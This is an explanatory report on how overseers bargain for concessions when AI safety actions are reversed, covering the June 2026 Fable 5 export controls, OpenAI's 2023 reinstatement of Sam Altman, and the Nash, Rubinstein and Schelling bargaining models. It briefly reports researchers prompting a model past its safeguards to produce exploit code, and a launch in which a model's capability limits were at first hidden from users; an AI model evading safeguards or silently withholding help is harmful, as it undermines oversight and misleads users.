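# Bargaining over concessions when an AI safety action is reversed

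## Safety actions, reversals and what is bargained over

People with authority over an AI company sometimes take a step to reduce the risk from its technology and then find that they cannot sustain it. For example, a board dismisses an executive and the staff threaten to leave, or a state bans a product and a court suspends the ban. Whoever took the step must then decide what to ask for before giving way. They have to secure any concessions while the restriction is still in force, because once the executive is back at work or the product is on sale again, the other side has nothing left to bargain for and any further concession is voluntary.

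Economists study such exchanges in bargaining theory, and lawyers have long negotiated them in settlements between governments and companies. There are few AI cases, and nearly all date from 2023 or later.

### Terms

An overseer is a person or body, such as a board of directors, a regulator or an attorney general, with authority to restrain an AI developer. For example, in September 2026 Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, from building new models without independent guardrails, as Stan reported in *Stop calling it safe* (2026).

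A safety action is a step that an overseer or developer takes to reduce risk. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, postponed pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the first large stage of building a model.

A reversal undoes all or part of a safety action. The US Commerce Department partly reversed one on 26 June 2026, when it let Anthropic restore its Mythos 5 model to a small group of users. Fortune (2026) reported that the department announced no change for a sister model, Fable 5.

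A concession is something the other side gives in return for the reversal, such as a promise to let government testers examine the next model before its release.

Leverage is the ability to get better terms because failing to reach a deal would hurt the other side more. A regulator that can wait has leverage over a company that loses sales every day its main product is off the market.

A party's fallback is what it gets if the talks end without agreement. If a board refuses to reinstate a dismissed executive, its fallback may be a company with hardly any staff.

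### Five causes of reversal

Safety actions are reversed for five main reasons: staff or investors revolt, a political authority overrides the overseer, a court rules against it, competitors pull ahead, or somebody deals with the danger that prompted the action. The last kind of reversal is a success, and the overseer chooses it freely because the restriction is no longer needed. In the other four cases, the overseer would keep the restriction if it could, and the concessions it can still obtain depend on what its opponents need from it.

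The nearest AI case to a success of this kind began on 12 June 2026. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a way of prompting Fable 5 past its safeguards to make it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company worked with the government on a new classifier, a small automated system that screens requests, that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June,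 though Mythos 5 came back only for American organisations with federal approval, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

The government had strong leverage throughout, because its order was in force and a product only days old was earning nothing. Alongside the fix, Anthropic announced four commitments: early access for government testers to its most advanced models, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks (techniques that get round a model's safeguards), staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a shared voluntary standard for the industry. It is hard to say how much of this was a concession, because anything the company would have done anyway does not count as one. Anthropic had cooperated with the government on testing for nearly two years, and it described the commitments as a mixture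 of existing work and new proposals. It is also not certain that the government acted only because the danger had passed. When it eased the first part of the order, a Commerce Department spokesman quoted by Fortune mentioned both security and keeping America the global leader in AI.

A revolt by staff or investors puts the overseer in a much weaker position, because the rebels can wreck the organisation it governs. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him days later after most of the staff threatened to leave. Even in a revolt, the board still has some leverage, because only it can lawfully reinstate an executive or appoint new directors, and the rebels want it to do so quickly and without a lawsuit.

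A political override can leave an overseer with nothing to bargain with. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed in October 2023. The revocation was one of many rescissions, according to a law firm's alert, *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025). The officials who wrote and carried out the order had no vote on revoking it, and Trump did not need to show that it had done harm. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale, who thought the order too long but declined to name anything harmful in it.

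Measures that survive an override mostly rest on some other authority. The Conference Board, a business research group, noted at the time that the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, had a legal foundation separate from the revoked order, though its future was unclear. The institute survived as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards during the June 2026 dispute. Other overseers can also stay active. Six months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI, they were increasingly doing so, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

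If the override needs a new statute, defenders of the old one may have votes to trade. Colorado repealed and replaced its AI Act on 14 May 2026, and LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) separates the duties that survived from those the legislature scrapped. That a duty survived does not prove anyone bargained for it. Colorado also remained in the dispute after scrapping some duties. In July, a federal proposal still singled out the repealed law for its ban on "algorithmic discrimination", as Sequeira reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

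A defeat in court is often provisional, and both sides have something to lose until the final ruling. Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification", which means making realistic intimate images from ordinary photographs of identifiable people, took effect on 1 August 2026 with penalties of up to $500,000. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on free-speech grounds. The trial court declined to block the law, chiefly because xAI had waited about three months after its passage to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. On 2 October a federal appeals court suspended enforcement during the appeal, in a single sentence that gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026). The state says it will keep defending the law. If the state wins, xAI will face the penalties again, and if it loses, other states will find similar bans harder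 to defend. Either side could therefore gain by settling before a final ruling, after which the loser will have very little to offer.

Competition differs from other causes of reversal because the rivals whose conduct forces the reversal are usually not in the negotiation. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework first published in September 2023, committed the company to pausing development if safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic dropped the commitment on 24 February 2026. In a passage of the new policy quoted by PC Gamer, it argues that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons: its tests often could not determine whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and the federal government had shown little interest in safety rules.

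In place of the commitment, the company offered regular reports on its models' risks, a public list of non-binding safety goals, and a promise to try to match a competitor's more effective safeguards where the cost was comparable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund suggested some easy additions, including minimum staffing for the safety goals and a board vote before the company released models above a certain capability. But nobody outside the company had to consent to the change, so critics' only leverage was the company's reputation.

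Restraint by rivals would have been worth more than any of these substitutes, but a single company cannot supply it. In September 2026 the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). In November, Anthropic delayed its next model and paused the general release of new advanced models, a pause Eadicicco described in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). This sequence fits the view that a developer holds back more readily when its rivals say they will too, although the endorsements were not binding.

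### When a reversal is right

An overseer under pressure to undo a safety action may have been wrong to take it. There is a fair case that the June 2026 order was a mistake. Anthropic found that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research. Neither source is fully independent, since Anthropic was testing its own defence and Moussouris had received the Amazon report from Anthropic. If they are right, users lost the models for more than two weeks over an ability that was available elsewhere. The new classifier, added as a remedy, also stops more harmless requests during routine coding.

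Other actions have a defensible aim and a bad design. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with limits on how far it would help people build advanced language models. Anthropic at first meant these limits to be invisible, so a user would not have known that a less capable model was answering, as Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* explained. AI researchers protested, and within days Anthropic made the limits visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff", in a statement to Wired that Willison (2026) reproduced. Willison thought dropping the limits altogether would have been much better, but for anyone who believed in their purpose this was a good reversal, because Anthropic stopped hiding the limits but kept them in place.

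The abandoned pause commitment is a harder case. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably, because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would have triggered costly safeguards or a pause. However, they thought the change made the release of unacceptably risky models more likely, and feared other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

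A concession is worth having if it reduces a risk that will remain after the restriction ends, not simply because the overseer can obtain it. An overseer who has lost confidence in the original action might be tempted to keep it in place and trade it for an unrelated safeguard. This may work once, but developers will then have reason to treat every safety order as an opening bid, and they will take the next order less seriously even if it is well founded.

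### Forms of agreement

The form in which the two sides record their terms determines who can act on a breach.

| Form | What it is | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Public promise | A statement by a company or government of what it will do | Usually nobody in court, though a consumer regulator may act on a promise that deceived buyers |
| Contract | An exchange of promises that the law treats as binding | The parties, who can sue for damages or sometimes for performance; outsiders rarely can |
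| Memorandum of understanding | A signed statement of agreed terms, whose legal force depends on its wording | The signatories if the wording is binding, otherwise nobody |
| Deferred prosecution agreement | A deal in which prosecutors file charges but hold them back while a company meets set terms | The prosecutors, who can take the charges forward |
| Consent decree | A settlement that a court adopts as its own order | The court, through its contempt power, usually at the request of the party that sued |

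Anthropic's four commitments of June 2026, as published, are public promises. The government's practical remedy for a breach would be to restrict the models again, which is a heavy penalty for a late report or a missed test. The pause commitment was also a public promise, and Anthropic ended it by publishing a new version of the policy. Such promises can become enforceable later if legislators write them into law. Anthropic points out that California and New York, among others, have begun to require companies to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, which companies first did voluntarily.

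An overseer cannot always choose the strongest form of concession. A deferred prosecution agreement requires a criminal charge, and a consent decree requires a lawsuit and a judge willing to approve the terms. A state attorney general can sue and settle by consent decree. A board facing a staff revolt over a weekend has no such case to settle, so it can use only contracts, appointments and promises.

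## What the OpenAI board obtained when it reinstated Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023 and agreed to take him back late the following Tuesday, on what amounted to five conditions. The directors said little about their reasons at the time. Much of the detail emerged only in 2026, first in a New Yorker profile of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, and then under oath in *Musk v. Altman*. In that case Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning its charitable mission.

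### Five days in November

On the Friday, the directors held all the formal power. OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary, and since a nonprofit has no owners, nobody outside the board could vote the directors out. The board had six members. Two were Altman and Brockman, who chaired it. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported from the trial that these four voted unanimously to dismiss Altman. They also removed him and Brockman from the board.

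Altman and Brockman no longer had votes, but they could still reach the staff. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports that the two men were calling employees to say "There's been an evil coup". The directors' public statement accused Altman of a lack of candour with the board but gave no examples.

The two sides began talks on Saturday, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI brings back Sam Altman as CEO just days after his firing*, an Associated Press story. They argued about Altman's future role and which directors would stay. That weekend, Altman exchanged texts about who should sit on a new board with Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce. Musk's lawyer presented the texts at the trial. According to *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On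 to His Kids*, the three men discussed appointments that would please them all, including Taylor's own.

Meanwhile, the directors needed someone to run the company. They had made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, but she turned against them, and they replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Shear could lead the company if the talks failed, but he could not provide its staff.

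The directors lost their fallback on Monday, when Microsoft hired Altman and Brockman and offered jobs to OpenAI's other employees, who numbered more than 700. Hundreds said they would go. Employees who resigned in protest would no longer have to look for work. The whole staff could move together to Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and already had rights to its existing technology, and the directors would have had very little left to govern. The same morning Sutskever publicly expressed regret and joined the call for the board to resign.

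The offer still left Altman's side with reasons to settle. Nadella said on Monday that he was open to Altman returning to OpenAI if the company fixed its governance problems, and he later testified that he had wanted to protect Microsoft's investment. The staff had money at stake too. Thrive, a venture capital firm, put a large investment in OpenAI on hold and suggested it would go ahead only if Altman returned, according to eDiscovery Today's *Sam Altman May Control* (2026), a summary of the New Yorker profile. This gave employees a reason to back Altman and to prefer his return to a mass move to Microsoft, which would presumably have ended the deal.

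### What the directors still held

Four directors remained after the dismissal, so reinstating Altman required three votes. With Sutskever on Altman's side, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo could block reinstatement unless two of them agreed to it.

Using this veto might have destroyed the organisation the directors were responsible for. A person familiar with the talks told the Associated Press that the directors did not want the company to fail or its employees to defect. *OpenAI #12*, a commentary by the newsletter writer thezvi on Keach Hagey's reporting for the Wall Street Journal, argues that Altman was willing to destroy OpenAI and the board was not. That is a critic's view of Altman, but Sutskever's testimony supports the claim about the board. He said he had changed his mind because he feared that the instability would destroy OpenAI, and he called his reversal "a Hail Mary", a last,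 desperate attempt. He also stood to lose personally from a collapse because he owned part of the company. At the trial he valued his stake at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

The directors had bargaining power because the staff demanded their resignations and nobody could force them to resign. The Associated Press's source said the directors resisted resigning as a group. They also did not want Altman and Brockman back on the board, or new colleagues who might not stand up to the two men. The directors were under personal pressure too. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reported that Toner later said a company lawyer had tried an "intimidation" tactic on her.

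The directors also knew why they had acted, and almost nobody else did. Sutskever had given the board a 52-page memo, and Murati had supplied much of its material, including screenshots, according to The Verge (2026). The directors made very little use of this knowledge. In thezvi's reading of Hagey's reporting, they stayed quiet largely to protect Murati as a source, and did not tell her why they had dismissed Altman when they asked her to take over. If so, their silence protected Murati but also helped drive her away as an ally.

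Disclosure might not have saved the directors either. Marantz told WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* that there was no smoking gun, only an accumulation of small incidents. Such a case takes time to explain, and the directors had only a weekend. People on a call after the dismissal told the New Yorker that the directors pressed Altman to acknowledge a pattern of deception and that he answered, "I can't change my personality." Altman told the magazine he did not recall this. Toner gave a fuller public account in May 2024, including the complaint that the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). By then she had been off the board for six months and could no longer use the information to win concessions.

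### The five conditions and their fate

OpenAI announced "an agreement in principle" late on Tuesday 21 November. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Taylor became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat.

The last condition was an outside investigation into Altman and the events behind his dismissal. OpenAI had already announced one before the deal, but Farrow said in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that the departing directors had demanded it as a condition of leaving. The demand was sensible, because a new board could easily have dropped an inquiry it had not started.

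On 8 March 2024, OpenAI announced the results of the investigation and a larger board. Gerut (2024) reported in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that both Altman and Brockman were rejoining the board, but the company's announcement names only Altman.

| Condition | Position after 21 November 2023 | Later fate |
|---|---|---|
| Altman off the board | Chief executive without a board seat | Rejoined the board under the announcement of 8 March 2024, after 108 days |
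| Brockman off the board | President without a board seat | Not among the directors OpenAI named in March 2024, though the board declared full confidence in him as a leader |
| D'Angelo stays | One of three directors, and the only one from the old board | Still a director in March 2024, but one of seven |
| Two new directors | Taylor as chair, and Summers | Both oversaw the March 2024 expansion; Taylor was still chair when he testified in May 2026 |
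| Outside investigation | Promised, with no published terms | The law firm WilmerHale started on 8 December 2023; OpenAI published a summary on 8 March 2024 |

The agreement spared the directors some of what they had resisted, but these gains soon faded. One of the four directors kept a seat. Altman and Brockman stayed off the board while it chose new members and investigated the dismissal, when their absence mattered most.

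It is harder to judge whether the new directors would stand up to Altman. According to eDiscovery Today, Altman worked with Nadella to select Taylor and Summers, and the texts shown at the trial also suggest this. But the old directors had to agree to the names, so they presumably found them acceptable. OpenAI also maintained in court that its nonprofit board really can appoint and dismiss executives. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, raised a different concern, testifying that the replacements lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the people who had left.

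The enlarged board also adopted new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline and a committee on OpenAI's mission. These measures may have been useful, but the announcement did not give their terms, and nobody has reported that the old directors bargained for them.

### The WilmerHale review

The investigation was the condition most likely to outlast the directors who asked for it, because it could have put their evidence on record. A special committee of the new board hired WilmerHale seventeen days after the agreement. OpenAI's announcement does not name the committee's members. Farrow said that two directors Altman had helped install oversaw the review. *OpenAI #16*, thezvi's commentary on the New Yorker profile, identifies them as Taylor and Summers.

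Over three months, WilmerHale's lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, executives and advisers to the old board. OpenAI said the lawyers examined the management and governance complaints the old board had heard, and other issues they identified themselves, and briefed the committee several times.

WilmerHale traced the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion and that their public statement of 17 November accurately gave their reasons. It criticised them for acting hastily and for failing to warn key stakeholders, hold a full inquiry or let Altman respond. It also concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The committee then endorsed the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman.

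These findings are compatible with almost any view of Altman's honesty. A board may be free to dismiss someone without having to, and the directors could have stated their reasons accurately but still been mistaken in their beliefs. As Gerut noted, the summary did not explain what caused the loss of trust.

Farrow said that he and Marantz had confirmed that WilmerHale delivered its findings only in oral briefings, and that the public received only a press release of about 800 words. He contrasted this with the firm's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which produced hundreds of published pages. Many current and former employees told the New Yorker that the lack of disclosure shocked them. According to eDiscovery Today's summary, some criticised the inquiry as a "hunt for clear criminality" designed to acquit Altman. If they are right, the investigators were looking for the wrong thing,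 because the directors had accused Altman of misleading them, which is often not a crime.

The special committee defended the review as extensive, saying it had given WilmerHale the resources and authority for a comprehensive job and that many employees and past and present directors had cooperated. It described a scope much wider than criminality. It also published the conclusion that Altman's accusers had stated their reasons accurately, which it had little reason to do if it wanted only to clear him. But without a written report, outsiders cannot tell which description of the scope is right.

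People close to the company also disagree about who heard the findings. Altman told the New Yorker he believed that all the directors who joined after his return had received the oral briefings. A person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie", while Farrow acknowledged that Altman might have been misinformed. If there had been a written report, the company could show who had received a copy. Some directors told the magazine that doubts about the review might make another investigation necessary. Farrow added that shareholders could demand the underlying documents under Delaware law if OpenAI goes public.

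### Was the dismissal a safety action?

WilmerHale found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety, security or the pace of development. The directors' testimony in 2026 is mostly consistent with this. Toner said they acted because of "a pattern of behavior", not a single cause, involving Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to board oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley made the same two complaints and said that senior leaders had also raised concerns. She testified, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

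Sutskever came closer to calling it a safety matter. He had worried about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. At the other directors' request, he wrote a report accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence" (AI that can match people at most intellectual work).

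Altman rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest. Under cross-examination he said he believed he was trustworthy, and when Musk's lawyer asked whether he always told the truth, he answered, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not" (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*). Taylor also testified, but he had not been on the board that dismissed Altman. The jury did not settle whether Altman was dishonest. It found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

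Several of the alleged lies were about safety checks. Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). In Hagey's account, Altman claimed that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner discovered that it had approved only one. Microsoft had tested an early version of the model in India without a required safety review. The New Yorker reported that Altman failed to mention this during many hours of briefings, and that McCauley learned of it from an employee who took her aside after a meeting.

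Altman's supporters had an interest in describing his firing as a safety decision, because that made the directors look like ideologues. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested in OpenAI, wrote during the crisis that the directors had misapplied their "religion of 'effective altruism'", a philanthropic movement with many members who worry about AI. In *OpenAI #12*, thezvi calls the safety explanation a false story that Altman's allies spread, and says ordinary executive misconduct was reason enough to dismiss him.

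The two descriptions are closer than they look. None of the directors testified that a particular product was too dangerous to release. But a board learns about risky products largely from its chief executive, and it cannot oversee safety if it cannot believe him. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk's side, argued similarly that a board could not accept the conduct alleged in the case of the model that did not go through review, even if the model turned out to be safe. On this view, the dismissal was a safety action, although no specific danger prompted it.

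The conditions covered who sat on the board and what had already happened, and none of the published terms protected OpenAI's safety work. Earlier in 2023, the company had promised 20% of the computing power it had then secured to its Superalignment team, which studied how to keep very powerful AI under control. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told the New Yorker that it got between 1% and 2%. OpenAI disbanded the team shortly after Sutskever left in May 2024. At the end of that year, it told its AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of advanced AI, that it would dissolve that team too. A term repeating the 20% promise might not have saved either team, but it would have given D'Angelo a specific figure to compare with the computing power the Superalignment team received.

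### What the conditions left open

When it announced the agreement, OpenAI said it was still working out the details. For most of the conditions it never published any.

The public terms did not say how long Altman and Brockman would be excluded from the board or what would have to happen before either could return. Altman returned when the review ended, by decision of a board on which only D'Angelo remained from the old one. The terms also did not limit what either man could do as an executive, including any part he might play in choosing future directors.

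D'Angelo kept a seat on the board but gained no special power. He had no announced veto over Altman's return or new appointments, so the board could dilute his vote by adding members. He also had no guaranteed term. By March 2024 he may not have wanted a veto, since Taylor described the board's confidence in Altman and Brockman as unanimous.

The agreement named Taylor and Summers as directors but did not require new directors to meet any criteria, such as experience in AI safety or independence from Altman and Microsoft. It also gave the departing directors no say over later appointments, so Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo could choose the rest of the board as they liked.

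The public terms were least complete on the investigation. They did not specify who would oversee it, whether it would cover Altman's candour in general or only the events of November, or whether the investigators had to write a report. They did not entitle the former directors to see or correct the findings, nor did they specify what the board would have to do if the investigators concluded that Altman had lied.

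## Estimating leverage before acting

OpenAI's directors found out how little leverage they had only after they dismissed Altman. An overseer can roughly estimate its leverage beforehand with three models that economists developed between 1950 and the 1980s. The models drastically simplify real negotiations and can produce very different estimates for the same dispute, so an overseer also needs to know which one fits.

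In an invented case, a board has dismissed its chief executive and is now considering reinstatement. If the two sides agree on terms, they have 100 units of value to divide. The board's units stand for the control and safeguards it keeps, and the executive's for money, position and freedom of action. The example assumes for now that the two sides can divide these units as easily as cash.

### Fallbacks and the surplus

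In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked how much two people should each expect to gain from the opportunity to bargain. In the simplest case, each gets their fallback plus half of the surplus, which is the amount an agreement adds to their combined fallbacks.

Suppose a deal is worth 100 units in total. The board's fallback is worth 40, because it has a competent interim chief and expects the staff to stay. The executive's fallback, a decent job elsewhere, is worth 20. The two fallbacks add up to 60, so a deal creates a surplus of 40. Each side gets its fallback plus half the surplus, which gives the board 60 and the executive 40.

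Then the staff threaten to follow the executive to a rival. The board's fallback drops to 5, because it would be governing a nearly empty company, and the executive's rises to 60. The surplus is now 35, so the board gets 22.5 and the executive 77.5. The board has lost 37.5 units, although its legal powers have not changed.

Nash derived the equal split from conditions that a reasonable outcome should meet. No other available deal should be better for both sides, and two sides in identical positions should get the same. Removing deals that the two sides would not have chosen should not change the outcome. He proved that only the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks meets all these conditions. Before the staff revolt, a 60–40 division gives each side a gain of 20, and the product is 400. If the board took 65, the gains would be 25 and 15, and the product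 would fall to 375.

Nash measured gains by people's preferences among gambles, so a side that is more afraid of a breakdown gets less. Suppose the board's satisfaction grows with the square root of its gain, so that it would accept a poor but certain deal over a gamble on a better one. The product is then largest when the board gains about 13 of the 40 surplus units and the executive about 27. The board ends up with 53 units instead of 60, even though its fallback is the same.

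In the model, the board also gains from preparation, because each unit it adds to its own fallback raises its result by half a unit. If it had found a successor whom most of the staff would accept, and this had raised its fallback after the revolt from 5 to 25, it would have received 32.5 units instead of 22.5.

### The cost of waiting

Nash's model leaves out time. Ariel Rubinstein added it in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), in which two sides take turns making offers. The side that receives an offer can accept it, which ends the bargaining, or refuse and make its own offer in the next round. A deal loses value for both sides as it is delayed, and a side's δ (delta) is the fraction of the value it keeps if the deal comes one round later. A side with a δ of 0.95 loses 5% of the value with each round of delay, while a side with a δ of 0.8 loses 20%.

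The solution depends on one observation: a proposer never needs to offer more than the other side could get by refusing and waiting a round. Let x be side 1's share when it proposes, and y be side 2's share when it proposes. If side 2 refuses an offer, it can get y in the next round, which is worth δ2y to it today. Side 1 therefore offers exactly δ2y and keeps the rest, so x = 1 − δ2y. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − δ1x. Putting the second equation into the first gives the share of whoever proposes first:

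x = (1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1δ2)

In theory the two sides settle at once, because both can work out what a delay would cost them.

If the overseer proposes first and both sides have a δ of 0.95, the overseer gets about 51%. If the overseer's δ is 0.8 and the executive's is still 0.95, the overseer gets only about 21%. Proposing first matters much less than patience, since the impatient overseer would still get about 17% if the executive made the first offer. When offers follow one another very quickly, the advantage of going first disappears and each side's share depends only on how fast the two are losing value, so an overseer that loses value four times as fast as the executive gets a fifth.

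Patience in this sense depends mainly on how delay affects each side, not on temperament. A board that loses engineers every day has a low δ even if its directors are calm. A regulator may have a high δ because its staff and budget will be the same next month. If an overseer has a δ of 0.95 and a developer has a δ of 0.8, the overseer gets about 83% when it proposes first. The US government was closer to this position in its June 2026 dispute with Anthropic.

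### Alternatives that require leaving

If the invented executive can take the rival's job only by giving up on reinstatement for good, the job is an outside option, which affects the bargain differently from a fallback. In *An Outside Option Experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) complained that economists had often "naively" put outside options into Nash's formula as if they were fallbacks. In their analysis, an outside option changes the deal only if its holder would otherwise leave to take it.

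Suppose the board and the executive are equally patient and would split the 100 units evenly. If the executive's outside option is worth 20, the board can ignore a threat to take it, because the executive would be giving up 50 units to get 20. If the option is worth 60, the threat is credible, and the board has to offer 60 to keep the executive from leaving. It does not have to offer more, since the executive has no better option, so the board keeps 40.

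| What each side could get without a deal | Result if these are fallbacks | Result if these are outside options and patience is equal |
|---|---|---|
| Board 40, executive 20 | Board 60, executive 40 | Board 50, executive 50 |
| Board 5, executive 60 | Board 22.5, executive 77.5 | Board 40, executive 60 |

The staff revolt costs the board 37.5 units if the alternatives are fallbacks, but only 10 if they are outside options.

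The 1989 experiment tested which calculation better describes real bargainers. Pairs of subjects took turns proposing how to split £7, which shrank with each refusal. One member of each pair could leave with a fixed amount of £0, £2 or £4. If these amounts work like fallbacks, their holder should end up with roughly £3.50, £4.50 or £5.50, respectively. If they work like outside options, the results should be roughly £3.50, £3.50 and £4, because £2 is less than the holder would get by staying. The outside-option prediction performed well compared with the usual fallback method.

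A later study, Kahn and Murnighan's *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (1993), varied patience, outside options, the chance that the talks would be cut off, and who moved first, in every combination. The results largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, and the players often failed to get all the value available. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this. Still, where the theory predicted a larger difference between two situations, the players' behaviour also tended to differ more. An overseer can therefore trust the models more on the direction of a change, for example that a staff revolt will weaken the board, than on a figure such as 22.5.

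### Which model fits

The models are closely related despite their different answers. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) studies two versions of the game in which the sides take turns to make offers. The sides want to settle because they are impatient in the first version, and because the talks might break down in the second. As this pressure to agree becomes very small, both versions approach Nash's solution, but the right fallback to put into the formula differs. It is what each side receives while the dispute continues if they are impatient, and what each would have after the talks broke down if they fear a breakdown.

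The board therefore has to classify the executive's 60 units by how the executive would come to receive them. If the executive can work at the rival while negotiating a return, the 60 units are available during the dispute and belong in Nash's formula. The same is true if the talks might collapse without either side choosing to end them, for instance because the staff lose patience and sign contracts elsewhere. But if the executive has to choose between the rival and further talks, and nothing else is likely to end the talks, the 60 units are an outside option and only set a minimum on what the executive will accept.

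Real cases can be mixed. In November 2023, Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman while he could still return to OpenAI, which made the job look like a fallback. A move there by most of OpenAI's staff would have been much harder to undo. When the facts are this unclear, it seems sensible for a board to work out both possible results and plan for the worse one.

The value of preparing also depends on the model. In Nash's model, a successor who raises the board's fallback from 5 to 25 gains the board ten units. If the alternatives are outside options, the same successor gains it nothing, because the board already expects 40.

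Impatience can matter more than either kind of alternative. Suppose again that the board has a δ of 0.8 and the executive 0.95. The executive can then expect about 79 units just by waiting, so an outside option worth 60 adds nothing, and the board would gain nothing by having lawyers block the executive's new job. The board would do better to slow its own losses, perhaps with retention payments or an interim chief whom the staff trust. It would also benefit from a better outside option. If it could sell the company on terms worth 40 units to it, it would get at least 40 instead of about 21.

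### Binding oneself in advance

So far each side has responded to its circumstances, but the economist Thomas Schelling studied how negotiators change them. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) starts from a range of deals that both sides prefer to no deal. Within this range, each side would give way if it had to, and the other side knows it. The advantage therefore goes to a side that can show it is unable to give way.

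In Schelling's example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person and will forfeit $5,000 if the price is more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now cost $22,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to the buyer. A seller who knows about the bet and prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept. Dutta (2023) treats this struggle to commit as a third approach to bargaining, alongside Rubinstein's model and models based on reputation.

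Few negotiators can arrange such a bet, but Schelling found the same logic in ordinary institutions. A buyer's agent may be authorized to pay no more than $16,000 by directors who cannot meet again for months. Union officials may stir up their members so much before wage talks that the officials could not accept a low offer even if they wanted to. Employees who publicly threaten to resign can strengthen an executive in a similar way, since even an executive who encouraged them may not be able to call them off.

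An overseer can also bind itself. A statute might forbid a regulator from lifting a ban until a model has passed a named test. Before it dismisses anyone, a board might adopt a rule that no dismissed executive can return without an independent investigation and a written report. The other side has to know about the rule early enough to take it into account, and the board must be unable to repeal it quickly. The rule gives the directors hardly any leverage if they can waive it by a simple majority the same evening.

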